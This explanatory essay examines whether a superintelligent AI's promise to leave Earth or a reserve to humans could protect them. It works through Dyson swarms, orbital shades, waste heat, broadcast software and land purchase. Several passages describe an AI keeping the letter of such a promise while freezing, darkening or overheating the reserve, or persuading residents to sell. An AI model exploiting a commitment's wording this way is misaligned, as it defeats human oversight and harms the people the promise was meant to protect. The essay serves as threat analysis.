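# Territory Reserved for Humans by a Superintelligent AI, and Harms That Cross the Border Without Entry

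## What would it mean for an AI to leave the Earth, or part of it, to humans?

A superintelligent AI is an AI, or a group of AIs, far more capable than humans in almost every field, including strategy, science and engineering. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Nobody has built such an AI, but the statement notes that many leading AI companies hope to do so in the coming decade.

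Some writers have proposed that humans and a superintelligent AI could live alongside each other by dividing territory. A territorial guarantee is a commitment by the AI to leave a defined region, the reserve, to humans and stay out of it. The AI may use everything else. Even if the AI kept this promise and no machine ever crossed the border, the people inside could still end up with a dimmer Sun, a hotter climate or no title to their own land.

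### Versions of the guarantee

An early form of the idea appears in the work of the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec. In a 1992 speech, excerpted by Elon University, he argued that biological humans are adapted to the Earth and poorly equipped to colonise the universe, while machines will only get better at it, so "space will be theirs". His book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1998) described the economics. According to the summary in The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), Moravec expected fully automated corporations, which people would own only in name, to search the Solar System for power, mine asteroids and set up factories in space. From about 2050, humans would enjoy a long and wealthy retirement, in a position he compared to that of animals in a nature preserve, or pets. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he calls the post-biological minds living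 in space "Exes".

In this picture, the Earth stays human mostly because machines are expected to want to be elsewhere, where the interesting work is. Moravec doesn't seem to have thought this would last forever. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), a *Wired* profile of him, reports that he expected the machine civilisation to start in space and eventually subsume the Earth as well.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a scenario he calls "libertarian utopia", in which the Earth's surface is divided into three kinds of zone, easily told apart in satellite footage. Machine zones contain enormous robot-run factories and computing facilities but no biological life. In mixed zones, humans, robots, cyborgs and uploaded minds live side by side. Human-only zones ban technologically enhanced organisms and machines with general intelligence at or above the human level. The superintelligent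 AIs live in the machine zones and accept only one rule, the protection of private property, including property owned by humans. Groups of people created the human-only zones by banding together early on and forbidding the sale of land there to non-humans.

Tegmark writes that the machines' presence elsewhere has "little effect" on the people in these zones. He means economically, since the two economies barely interact, and he may be right about that. But the machine zones he describes put every atom to its most efficient use, and they share a planet and an atmosphere with these people. He leaves open whether heat or fumes from a neighbour would violate property rights. He doubts the arrangement would last, partly because AIs could persuade people to sell their property.

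Tegmark's scenario has a legal counterpart. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue, using game-theoretic models, that present law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma: each side's best move is to disable or destroy the other whatever the other does, though the conflict would badly harm both. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and bring tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage), as corporations already do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi likewise treats property rights as a stable way for humans and AIs to coordinate. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs could instead coordinate with each other and leave humans out. A border based on property titles also differs from one based on distance because owners can sell their land.

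Some people, mostly in online arguments, claim that a superintelligent AI will have no reason to bother with the Earth because space has so much room, energy and raw material. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky attributes this claim to "e/accs" (effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster). He rejects it on the ground that an AI indifferent to humans would not give up even a tiny share of the Sun's output for them. The claim also involves no promise by the AI. An AI that merely ignored the Earth would break no agreement if its plans later changed, and it would have even less reason to monitor its effects on the planet than an AI that had promised to leave the Earth to humans.

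A territorial guarantee is meant to keep the AI out of the humans' territory. Some similar arrangements give humans a place to live but leave the AI in it with them. Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" also divides the Earth into sectors, including a wildlife sector and several religious ones, but the AI enforces the rules in every sector. His "zookeeper" AI keeps some humans around much as people keep pandas.

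### How big the reserve is

A reserve could be a region of the Earth, as in Tegmark's human-only zones. It could be the whole Earth, as in Moravec's picture and the popular claim. Or it could be the Earth together with some of the space around it. The forum post *Sanctuary for Humans* suggests walling off either the Earth or the entire Solar System for humans only. Its reasoning is unusual: the post imagines that humans have kept control of AI and must decide what the rest of the universe is for, and it argues that they'll think more clearly once their own survival isn't at stake. An essay that the online magazine Mindplex ran in 2025 also arrives at a reserve the size of the Solar System. Its author expects most machine minds to leave for the stars in time, though they would keep "some kind of embassy" behind for humans who want to follow. (An embassy is an entry, of course, if one the hosts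 might welcome.)

The size of the reserve determines what can still cross its border. People in a regional reserve breathe air that was over a machine zone last week. A reserve covering the whole Earth has its air and oceans to itself, but its sunlight comes from 150 million kilometres outside the border. Extending the reserve to the Moon would keep machines out of the sky overhead, but would cover only about 1/390 of the distance to the Sun (384,400 km out of 149.6 million km). A reserve would have to reach the scale of the Solar System to include the Sun. Even then, signals from other stars would arrive, as they do now.

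### Why a border appeals

An AI might promise "I will not harm you" or "I will not come in". To tell whether it has kept the first promise, people need an account of harm and a way to trace harm to its cause, possibly through a chain of events that only the AI understands. If the AI argues that the new arrangement is good for them, they may not be able to refute its argument.

The second promise, to keep machines out of the territory, is much easier for people to check because they can look for machines inside the border. They don't have to know what the AI is thinking, understand its engineering or settle what a good human life consists of. People who disagree about a great deal can still agree that a robot is standing in a field. A breach also happens at a particular time and place, which makes it easier to protest than a slow decline.

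Whether an AI has entered the reserve is less clearly a yes-or-no question when its machines are very small. Moravec imagined robots that shrink to a few millimetres across, and a "bush robot" whose trillion fingers would each be a thousand atoms long. A satellite that could find a factory would miss these. The word "agent" is also unclear, since it might or might not cover a human resident whom the AI pays to collect soil samples. People drafting a guarantee could probably settle such cases by listing what counts as entry. The bigger problem is that even perfect detection of entry would not address most of the ways the AI could do damage.

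### Entry and effect

Entry means the physical presence of the AI's machines or agents inside the reserve. Harm without entry means damage to the people, land or climate inside the reserve caused by something done outside it. Entry and harm are easy to confuse because they often occur together, and for most of history an enemy had to enter a territory to damage it, but an AI could keep its machines and agents out of the reserve and still harm it.

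Suppose an AI promises to keep its machines out of human territory, and its plant fifty kilometres from the border releases a gas that drifts across. On any ordinary reading, the AI has kept its promise, whether the gas is steam or poison, because no machine has crossed. If the cloud consisted of microscopic machines, the same release would count as entry, though the difference might matter little to someone breathing it.

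A radio signal brings nothing solid into the reserve, and a resident receives it by choosing to switch on their own receiver. But it can carry a program that runs on the resident's computer. Tegmark tells a story, adapted from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which an extraterrestrial civilisation sends a message without leaving home. Humans run the software inside it and thereby start an AI that takes over the Solar System and wipes them out. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an AI has entered a reserve when a copy of it is running there on hardware that humans own. If the guarantee doesn't settle this in advance, the answer will depend on which side argues its case better.

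A mirror in orbit could direct extra sunlight onto the reserve, and that light would at least cross the border. A shade could harm people in the reserve by blocking sunlight that would otherwise have arrived. Because the harm comes from missing light, no rule about what may "cross", "enter" or "reach" the reserve would cover it.

A seed that blows across the border weighs almost nothing. It isn't a machine in the everyday sense, though an AI may have designed every gene in it. It grows and reproduces, and ten years later its descendants fill the valley.

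An AI can also enter the territory without doing harm, for example by sending a drone across the border to put out a forest fire. A rule against entry would forbid harmless acts like this one, but it would still permit some terrible things done from outside.

A rule that forbids effects on the reserve instead of entry would have to say how much of each effect is too much, because an AI could not exist nearby without having some effect. Every warm object radiates, every mass pulls on every other, and any machine visible from the reserve sends light into it. To set those limits, humans would need to know how large the effects can get.

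An AI could affect land reserved for humans without entering it in broadly five ways. It could change the sunlight that reaches the Earth, for instance with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun and capturing a sizeable share of its light. It could heat the planet, since almost all the energy that machines use ends up as waste heat. It could alter the air or the sea from outside a regional reserve. It could send in information, such as arguments, entertainment, offers or software. It could also trade with the people inside, or even buy their land. The last two depend partly on what the people inside do, such as listening or signing a contract, and it's less clear what should count as harm in those cases.

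### The Earth's energy balance

The physical routes mostly come down to one piece of bookkeeping. A planet warms or cools until it radiates as much energy as it receives. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, an astrophysical study of how long a planet can stay habitable while its inhabitants' energy use grows, write the balance for each square metre of the Earth's surface, on average, as

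S/4 × (1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

The left side is energy coming in and the right side is energy going out.

- S is solar irradiance, the power of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere: about 1,361 watts per square metre on a surface facing the Sun. The division by 4 is geometry. The Earth catches sunlight as a disc, with area πr², but that light has to serve a whole sphere, with area 4πr².
- A is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the planet reflects straight back to space, about 0.3.
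- Q is heat from technology, again per square metre of the whole Earth. Balbi and Lingam put it at about 0.04 watts today.
- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴, which relates an object's temperature to the heat it radiates.
- T is the average surface temperature in kelvin, about 288 K, or 15 °C.
- τ stands for the greenhouse effect. It is the fraction of the surface's radiation that escapes to space on balance, after the atmosphere has absorbed some and sent part of that back down.

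With today's values, the Earth absorbs 1,361/4 × 0.7, or about 238 watts per square metre. A surface at 288 K radiates about 390, so τ, the fraction that escapes to space, must be about 0.61. If the atmosphere let all of it out, τ would be 1 and the same sunlight would keep the surface at only about 255 K (−18 °C).

Each physical route changes one of these variables. Shading the Earth lowers S. Machines running on its surface raise Q. Gases that trap heat lower τ, and soot on ice or a spreading desert changes A. An AI can shade the Earth from near the Sun, and it can cause the other changes from a part of the Earth that the guarantee has left to it. The equation does not include information or trade.

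For small amounts of added heat, there's a shortcut. Because outgoing radiation grows with the fourth power of temperature, a 1% rise in the energy coming in needs only about a quarter of 1% more temperature to balance it. That gives

ΔT/T ≈ Q / (S(1 − A))

where ΔT is the warming. One extra watt per square metre, over the whole planet, yields 288/953, or about 0.3 K. To warm the Earth by a full degree takes about 3.3 watts per square metre (arithmetic). The same quarter rule covers lost sunlight: 1% less of it cools the surface by about 0.7 K.

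The equation has one temperature for the whole planet, so it can't give the climate of a particular reserve. It gives the temperature at which the planet settles, but leaves out the decades the oceans take to get there. Its most important omission is feedbacks. The shortcut holds A and τ fixed while T changes, but in reality they change too. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so τ falls. Melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, so A also falls.

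Balbi and Lingam checked their version of the formula against earlier climate simulations of waste heat. For 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. They call this good agreement, but the simulated figures were for the continental United States and western Europe, where winds carry much of the surplus heat away, so some of the match may come from offsetting errors. The gap is wider for the planet as a whole. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide, which traps a little under 4 extra watts per square metre, would eventually warm the planet by about 3 K. That works out to about 0.75 K for each extra watt per square metre, some two and a half times what the bare formula gives. If humans used the formula alone to set a limit on an AI's heat, they would get two to three times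 the warming they had agreed to.

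## What could machines around the Sun do to Earth without coming near it?

Sunlight is by far Earth's largest source of energy, and machines tens of millions of kilometres outside a reserve can change how much of it reaches the planet.

### What a Dyson swarm does with sunlight

In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that a technological species will tend to expand until it uses all the light of its star, perhaps within a few thousand years of industrialising. In his example, the species takes Jupiter apart and spreads its mass around the Sun, at twice the Earth's distance, as a shell two to three metres thick. He thought a solid shell would be unstable, and described "a loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star" (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *White Dwarfs and Dyson Spheres*, 2015).

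Dyson wanted astronomers to look for the heat from such a swarm. The star inside would be invisible, but the swarm would have to get rid of the energy it caught, so it would glow in the far infrared, at wavelengths of around 10 microns, with as much power as the star. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) states the general rule that a Dyson sphere in a steady state radiates away all the energy it receives, however it uses that energy. The exceptions are energy that the AI stores and energy that it sends out of the system in another form, such as a radio beam.

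Each collector casts a shadow directly away from the Sun and gives off heat in many directions. It can shade one place and heat another, so the effect on Earth depends on how the AI arranges the collectors.

### Dimmer sunlight

Suppose an AI puts machines only on the line between the Earth and the Sun. They absorb 1% of the light bound for Earth and radiate it as heat in all directions, so nearly all of the heat misses the planet. The Earth then absorbs about 2.4 fewer watts per square metre. Without feedbacks, this would cool it by 0.7 K. Feedbacks such as spreading ice would increase the cooling to nearly 2 K (arithmetic). The last ice age was probably about 6 K colder than preindustrial times, so about 3% less sunlight would take the Earth most of the way there.

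### A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit

Now suppose that the collectors surround the Sun inside the Earth's orbit and catch all its light. If the swarm radiates evenly in all directions, the total power flowing outward past the Earth is the same as before, so the Earth still receives 1,361 watts on each square metre facing the Sun, but all of it is infrared.

The temperature might not stay at 288 K, because two of the numbers in the energy balance apply only if the incoming energy is sunlight. Clouds and ice reflect about 30% of sunlight but very little thermal infrared, so the Earth would absorb close to 340 watts per square metre instead of 238. The greenhouse effect would add less warming, however, because it depends on air letting sunlight in more easily than it lets heat out. Air that absorbs outgoing infrared also absorbs incoming infrared, and sends some of it back to space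 before it reaches the ground.

In the simplest model, a single layer of air absorbs the same share of infrared from above as from below. The greenhouse effect then cancels out, and the ground settles at the temperature where it radiates 340 watts per square metre, which works out to about 278 K, or 5 °C. The real atmosphere absorbs some wavelengths more than others. Dyson pointed out that it's transparent between 8 and 12 microns, so some of the heat from a swarm at about room temperature would reach the ground directly. A hotter swarm would radiate at shorter wavelengths, which the air absorbs differently. Still, the Earth might well stay warm enough for liquid water.

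Plants would still die, because photosynthesis needs light at roughly 0.4 to 0.7 microns, and a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would have a temperature of about 630 K (arithmetic), too cool to glow visibly. People on Earth would live under a warm, dark sky. They could grow some food under lamps for as long as they had another source of power, but forests, grasslands and plankton would have no light they could use. A guarantee that limited only changes in the Earth's temperature might not cover any of this.

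The Earth stays warm only if the AI lets the heat from its machines escape. If the AI instead beamed a third of the Sun's power out of the Solar System, for example to push spacecraft to other stars, the same single-layer model would give a surface temperature of about 251 K, or −22 °C (arithmetic).

### A swarm with a hole in it

In a post for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines asking the AI to leave a hole in the swarm so that Earth gets some sunlight "not transformed to infrared". Suppose the AI leaves the hole and changes nothing else.

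The Earth then receives its normal sunlight through the hole, plus infrared from the rest of the swarm, which surrounds the Sun and radiates nearly all of its output. The infrared also comes to about 1,361 watts per square metre, so the incoming energy doubles. Temperature rises with the fourth root of energy, and the fourth root of 2 is about 1.19, so the surface warms from 288 K to about 342 K, or 69 °C. The single-layer model gives nearly the same answer. The ground now radiates 390 watts per square metre and the swarm adds 340, and a surface that radiates 730 is at about 337 K. Both figures leave out feedbacks, and a world that hot would have far more water vapour in its air. Plants would still get their light through the hole, but the heat would kill most of them.

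The swarm's heat would become a problem long before the swarm was complete. A swarm that caught 0.3% of the Sun's light, but blocked none of the sunlight headed for Earth, would add about 1 watt per square metre of heating to the planet. At 1%, it would add about 3.4 watts per square metre, a little less than a doubling of carbon dioxide does. That would eventually warm Earth by about 2.5 K if climate feedbacks respond to this heat as they do to carbon dioxide (own calculation).

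An AI could keep its machines' waste heat off the Earth by building radiators that face away from it, much as a street lamp can have a hood on one side. The Earth takes up so little of the sky, as seen from the Sun, that shielding it may take few resources. But someone would have to ask for this, because a request to leave us our sunlight doesn't cover waste heat.

### A thin swarm without a hole

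A thin swarm with no hole would dim the Earth's sunlight but barely change its temperature. Suppose the collectors are spread evenly around the Sun, inside the Earth's orbit, and cover 1% of the sky as seen from the Sun. Those that pass in front of the Sun block 1% of the Earth's light, but heat radiated by the other collectors roughly makes up for the loss. In the single-layer model, the surface cools by only about 0.1 K, compared with 0.7 K for a shade that blocks the same amount of light without sending any heat to the Earth. At 10% coverage, every field on Earth would lose a tenth of its light, and the average temperature would fall by about 1 K before feedbacks (arithmetic).

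Farmers would notice a tenth less light, but they would be less likely to notice the early stages of dimming. Wright suggests that a swarm might grow piecemeal and never be a single engineering project. No single collector would make a measurable difference, and the AI might never decide to dim the Earth.

### Peters's swarm beyond the Earth's orbit

An AI could avoid blocking any of the Earth's sunlight by building farther from the Sun than the Earth is. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Ian Marius Peters, 2025) studies how a Dyson sphere made of solar cells would affect the Earth. The physics is serious, though Peters told pv magazine that he regarded the project as "absurd and comical" at today's scale.

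He found that spheres inside the Earth's orbit fail because they get too hot for their solar cells or because they block the Earth's sunlight. Solar cells lose efficiency as they heat up, and even a sphere at the Earth's own distance from the Sun, one astronomical unit (AU), would be at about 400 K, where the efficiency limit for the best cell material is 25%. According to the abstract, only a sphere that extends beyond the Earth's orbit lets life on Earth persist while keeping the cells cool enough to work.

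A complete sphere outside the Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the planet as usual, but it would also heat it. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports a warming of 140 K. Sunlight comes from one direction, so its average over the Earth's surface is a quarter of its full intensity. Heat from the sphere would arrive from every direction, day and night, without that reduction. A closed black shell just beyond the Earth's orbit would add about 1,361 watts to every square metre of the planet. Adding the 390 watts per square metre that the ground radiates now gives, by simple arithmetic, a surface temperature of about 419 K. That is some 130 K hotter than today, close to the reported figure.

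The heat falls off with the square of the shell's radius. At 2.13 AU, a complete shell would add about 300 watts per square metre and still warm the Earth by more than 40 K (arithmetic). Peters therefore proposed a partial sphere at that distance. It would cover 22% of the sky, convert 4% of the Sun's output into electricity (15.6 × 10²⁴ watts) and warm the Earth by less than 3 K. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Peters thinks the Solar System has enough material, but says people would need a way to control the planet's temperature before trying anything like this.

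The figure of 3 K could double if the AI chose a different coating for the panels, which would be 170 million kilometres from Earth. Plain black panels that radiated equally from both faces would add about 33 watts per square metre at the Earth and warm it by about 6 K (arithmetic). The warming is lower in Peters's design, presumably mostly because the cells facing the Sun behave as a "grey body", which emits less heat than a black one, and a black layer on the outside sheds heat away from the Sun.

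The model also simplifies a good deal. Peters told pv magazine that it is a detailed-balance calculation, in which conservation of energy is enough to answer all the relevant questions. Such a calculation has the same limits as the bare formula. If the 3 K leaves out feedbacks too, the real warming could be about 7 K. Machines that use the electricity will turn it into heat somewhere, and a swarm that used it all on the spot would radiate that heat as well as the panels' own losses.

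An AI might also not want to build so far out. Capturing the same share of the Sun's light at 2.13 AU takes about thirty times as much collecting area as at Mercury's distance. Wright finds that, for computation and for work such as sending out radio beams, the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, very hot sphere. Solar cells like those Peters studied couldn't withstand the heat, but a superintelligent AI may not use solar cells. So the design that uses the least material would probably sit between the Earth and the Sun.

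### How big the hole has to be

If the collectors are inside the Earth's orbit, they need a hole to let sunlight reach the Earth. Yudkowsky estimates that this would use up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about one part in two billion. That is the correct share for the light that lands on the Earth (the area of the planet's disc, πR², divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, 4πD²), but the hole has to be thousands of times larger than that share implies.

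The reason is that the Sun isn't a point. Lacki (2026), in *Dust to Dust*, gives its angular radius at the Earth's distance as 0.27°, so it looks about half a degree wide. Light reaches the Earth from every part of that disc, and all those rays together fill a tapering tube, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as the Earth at the other. A hole in a swarm has to be as wide as the tube is at that point:

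width = (1 − x) × 1,392,000 km + x × 12,700 km

where x is how far the swarm is along the way from the Sun to the Earth. Halfway, the hole must be about 700,000 km across, which is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ of the sphere at that distance. That's about 12,000 times the share in Yudkowsky's post (arithmetic).

If an AI cut the smaller hole instead, people on Earth would see only a tiny patch of the Sun at any time, as if through a pinhole. Noon would be about one twelve-thousandth as bright as it is now, roughly the level of street lighting.

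The hole must also follow the Earth round the Sun once a year. Otherwise, the AI must leave an empty belt 700,000 km wide all the way round the Sun, along the plane of the Earth's orbit. At half the Earth's distance from the Sun, the belt takes up about 0.5% of the sphere (arithmetic). That's still small, but it's ten million times the share of sunlight that the Earth uses.

The AI could recover most of that light with a second set of collectors beyond the Earth's orbit, because nearly everything that passes through the hole or the belt misses the Earth. It would then be back to giving up about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, but it would have to build the extra collectors and keep their heat off the Earth as well.

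A ring of collectors in the plane of the Earth's orbit, halfway between the Earth and the Sun and 700,000 km wide, would catch only 0.5% of the Sun's output but leave the Earth in permanent darkness. The ring's heat would replace only about 0.5% of the energy the Earth lost, so the planet would freeze. An AI that had promised to use no more than 1% of the Sun's light could do this without breaking its promise.

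### Keeping the hole open

Collectors that orbit the Sun under gravity alone can't leave a permanently empty belt along the Earth's orbital plane. Every such orbit lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so a collector whose orbit is tilted relative to the Earth's must cross the Earth's orbital plane twice per lap. To keep the belt clear, the AI would have to use another force to hold collectors above and below it.

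Sunlight could supply the force, because light pushes on whatever it hits. Lacki credits the engineer Colin McInnes with suggesting that parts of a swarm could float at high latitudes this way. At any distance from the Sun, a sheet that absorbs all the light falling on it can hover only if it weighs less than about 0.8 grams per square metre, because sunlight and gravity weaken at the same rate. Peters's panels work out at about 460 grams per square metre (arithmetic). Lacki also warns that hovering collectors could lose their balance if their steering failed or their surfaces became less reflective.

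Heavier collectors could orbit normally and turn edge-on whenever they passed in front of the Earth. At half the Earth's distance from the Sun, they would travel at about 42 km per second and take about four hours to cross the hole in the swarm (arithmetic). Turning them seems easy enough for a superintelligent AI, but it would have to work on every pass for as long as the swarm existed. Each collector that broke down would block a little of the Earth's sunlight on every later pass.

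A broken collector can also hit the others. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) calculates what happens to a swarm that nobody steers. The average time before a collector suffers a collision is roughly one orbital period divided by the share of the sky that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance with fully scrambled orbits, this is about two months. The collectors collide at tens of kilometres per second, and each collision can throw out hundreds of fragments that destroy more collectors. Lacki estimates that such a cascade could grind the whole swarm into fragments in about two days. The debris would spread everywhere, leaving no gap in the swarm.

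Collectors in orbits that never cross would not collide at first, but the pull of the planets and the push of sunlight would slowly change those orbits. One such change is the Lidov–Kozai cycle, in which a circular orbit gradually becomes a long, less tilted ellipse and then returns to its original shape. In the 2026 paper, Lacki estimates that this cycle takes around 150,000 years for an object at Earth's distance from the Sun that is disturbed by a planet like Jupiter. Lacki concludes that, without active upkeep, most such swarms would be short-lived compared with stars.

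An AI that promised only to build its swarm with a hole could keep that promise and still leave the Earth in the dark, because the hole would have to be steered to stay in line with the Earth. The steering would have to continue even after the AI changed its plans, turned its attention to other stars, or was replaced by a successor that had never agreed to anything.

### Shades much closer to home

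An AI could change how much sunlight reaches the Earth without building a Dyson swarm. The easiest place to do it is the first Lagrange point, L1, where the gravity of the Sun and the Earth lets a spacecraft keep pace with the Earth using little fuel. L1 is about 1.5 million km from the Earth towards the Sun, four times as far away as the Moon. In 1989, James Early proposed putting a shade 2,000 km across at L1 to offset the greenhouse effect, according to Centauri Dreams' *Sunshade* (2023).

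At that distance, a shade 2,000 km wide would cover about 2% of the Sun's disc as seen from Earth. One as wide as the Moon would cover about 6% and cool the planet by more than 4 K without feedbacks, or about 11 K with them (arithmetic).

Interest in the idea has picked up again recently. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, posted on 3 November 2025 (Kyunghyang Shinmun) that a large constellation of solar-powered AI satellites could prevent global warming by "making tiny adjustments in how much solar energy reached Earth" (quoted in Salon, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in February that SpaceX had filed plans with the US Federal Communications Commission for a million satellites that would in effect form a data-centre network, meant for computing. To block 1% of the Earth's sunlight from low orbit, a million satellites would each need about 1.3 square kilometres of surface, and all of them would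 have to stay over the daylight side (arithmetic), which orbiting satellites don't do.

Musk returned to the subject at the end of August 2026. According to mosregtoday.ru's *Рой спутников между Солнцем и Землей*, he was answering another user's joke about launching a "superintelligent" Dyson swarm to cool the Earth. He proposed satellites at the Lagrange points between the Earth and the Sun, launched by electromagnetic catapults on the Moon, and said this would deal with warming for about a billion years. Ecarma (2026) notes in *Musk’s wild new plan to save the world* that climate scientists haven't endorsed the plan and that it suits SpaceX's commercial interests. Kyunghyang Shinmun adds that such proposals could disrupt the climate system, and that mainstream scientists treat even discussing them as taboo.

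The taboo may be weakening. elbalad.news' *إيلون ماسك يطرح فكرة "حجب الشمس" لمواجهة الاحتباس الحراري* reports that in July 2026 NASA announced DimSun, a research concept for using a controlled cloud of dust at L1 to cut the Earth's sunlight by about 1.16%. That would reduce the sunlight the Earth absorbs by about 2.8 watts per square metre, enough to offset roughly three quarters of the warming effect of doubling carbon dioxide (arithmetic).

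These human proposals aim to help, but whoever runs the shade can change its setting, and the people under it may come to depend on it. Suppose the residents of a reserve keep burning coal and gas because an AI's shade is holding the temperature steady. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but a shade at L1 drifts out of place unless someone steers it. If the AI stopped steering, the warming that the shade had prevented would arrive within a few decades, much faster than if it had built up without a shade.

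## How much heat could machines elsewhere on Earth give off before the reserve suffered?

Suppose humans hold a reserve on part of the Earth, and the AI runs factories and computers on the rest. Even if the AI leaves the sunlight alone and sends nothing across the border, its machines give off heat, and air and water carry some of that heat into the reserve.

Heat from the machines would start to matter at about 1 watt per square metre averaged over the whole planet, which is about 25 times the heat given off by all human energy use today. A reserve next to the machines could suffer well before the average got that high.

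### Why the energy ends up as heat

Almost all the energy a machine uses turns into heat. A crane stores a little energy in the load it lifts, and a steelworks stores some in the metal, but most of that eventually becomes heat too. Computers store almost none. A chip pushes electric charge onto tiny wires and lets it drain away again, and the resistance of the wires turns the energy into heat. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of electricity therefore gives off very nearly a gigawatt of heat.

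Better chips give off less heat per calculation, but only down to a point. In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is 0 whatever it was before. The memory has become more orderly, and since the second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow disorder to simply vanish, the surroundings have to take it up as heat:

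E = kT ln 2

k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, report that today's best logic circuits typically use 100,000 times this minimum. They cite a 2014 review, so the gap may have narrowed since.

If an AI doubled its computing every year, about 17 years of growth would use up the 100,000-fold gain available from improving its chips to Landauer's minimum (100,000 is about 17 doublings). The minimum applies only to erasing bits, so an AI could in principle get below it with "reversible" computers that erase almost nothing, though these tend to be slow and correcting their errors still means erasing bits. Chilling the chips doesn't help on Earth, because the refrigerator gives off at least as much heat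 as the colder chips save.

A limit on heat therefore only indirectly limits how much an AI can think. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If an AI matched that efficiency, waste heat of 1 watt per square metre across Earth's surface would work out to about 25 trillion brains' worth of computing, or some 3,000 for every person alive. That is a lot, but an AI that kept growing would eventually reach the limit.

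### How the heat crosses the border

Sunlight heats the tropics more than the poles, and winds and ocean currents partly even this out. They already carry more than 5,000 terawatts of heat towards the pole in each hemisphere, so another 510 terawatts, or 1 watt per square metre of Earth's surface, would be a small addition.

Some of the heat would escape to space before it reached the reserve. Warming the column of air above one square metre of ground by one degree takes about 10 million joules, and the warmer column loses about 3.3 extra watts to space. At that rate, it takes about five weeks to lose most of its extra heat, and air can travel a long way in that time. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimates that microscopic machines drifting on an average wind of 10 metres per second could reach everywhere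 on Earth from a single starting point in about a month.

Heat in the air travels on the same winds. It would spread unevenly because winds double back and air crosses the equator slowly, so a reserve in the other hemisphere would get less of it. But a reserve at the same latitude couldn't rely on the heat escaping to space before it arrived. The sea moves heat more slowly and holds far more of it. Warming the top 100 metres by a degree takes about 40 times as much heat as warming all the air above them by the same amount (arithmetic). Heat that an AI released into the sea could come ashore months or years later.

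Distance from the machines matters a good deal. Suppose a machine zone 1,000 km across, upwind of the reserve, gave off 100 watts per square metre. Air moving at 10 metres per second would take 28 hours to cross it, and would reach the border about 1 degree warmer if the heat mixed through the full depth of the atmosphere, or about 8 degrees warmer if it stayed in the lowest kilometre (arithmetic). The actual warming would be somewhere in between, since hot air rises.

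The whole zone releases 100 terawatts. Averaged over the Earth, that is only 0.2 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet by no more than about 0.15 K. An AI could therefore stay well within a limit on the global average while people downwind lived through a permanent heatwave.

A single data centre has a much smaller effect. If a gigawatt site's heat mixes into a stream of air 2 km wide and 500 metres deep, moving at 3 metres per second, that air warms by about 0.3 degrees. On a still night, with wind at 2 metres per second and the heat staying within 100 metres of the ground, it warms by about 2 degrees. Once the plume is 20 km wide and 1 km deep in an ordinary breeze, the warming is less than a hundredth of a degree (arithmetic).

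These calculations assume that all the heat goes into the air as warmth. Sites cooled by evaporating water release much of it as vapour, which warms the air wherever it condenses. People living near such a site might well notice the difference, but people in a reserve 50 km away would not, unless the AI built the 100,000 such sites needed to fill the machine zone above.

### How much the planet can take

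Balbi and Lingam put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre averaged over the planet, compared with about 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that humans have added. Burning a tonne of coal warms the planet far more through its carbon dioxide than through its heat.

The Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres, so 1 watt per square metre is 510 terawatts. That is about 25 times present energy use of about 20 terawatts, or a little under five doublings. This much heat would warm the Earth by 0.3 K before feedbacks, or about 0.75 K with them, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

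In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) estimated that technology could release about 10¹⁵ watts of heat before it seriously disturbed the climate. He called this the "hypsithermal limit". It is about 2 watts per square metre, or 50 times present energy use. Climatologists had speculated that about twice as much might melt the polar ice caps. Freitas divided his limit by the heat that an active nanorobot would typically give off, and got a maximum of about 100 million tonnes of working nanorobots worldwide, or about 10 kg and 100 kilowatts for each of 10 billion people.

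Freitas called this estimate "fairly liberal", and it looks more so now. When he wrote, he considered the evidence on global warming inconclusive. Two watts per square metre of machine heat, added to the 2.7 from greenhouse gases, would be a good deal worse than a doubling of carbon dioxide. He also mentioned a stricter limit of about 10¹³ watts, roughly the level of energy use at the time, for people who wanted to better preserve the natural world. Human energy use alone has since passed that limit.

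He thought no engineering could get around the ceiling, and that giant sunshades in orbit would devastate photosynthesis. That seems too strong for modest amounts of heat, since a shade would have to block only about 0.8% of sunlight to cancel 2 watts per square metre (arithmetic). But the reserve would then depend on the AI's shade for as long as the machines ran.

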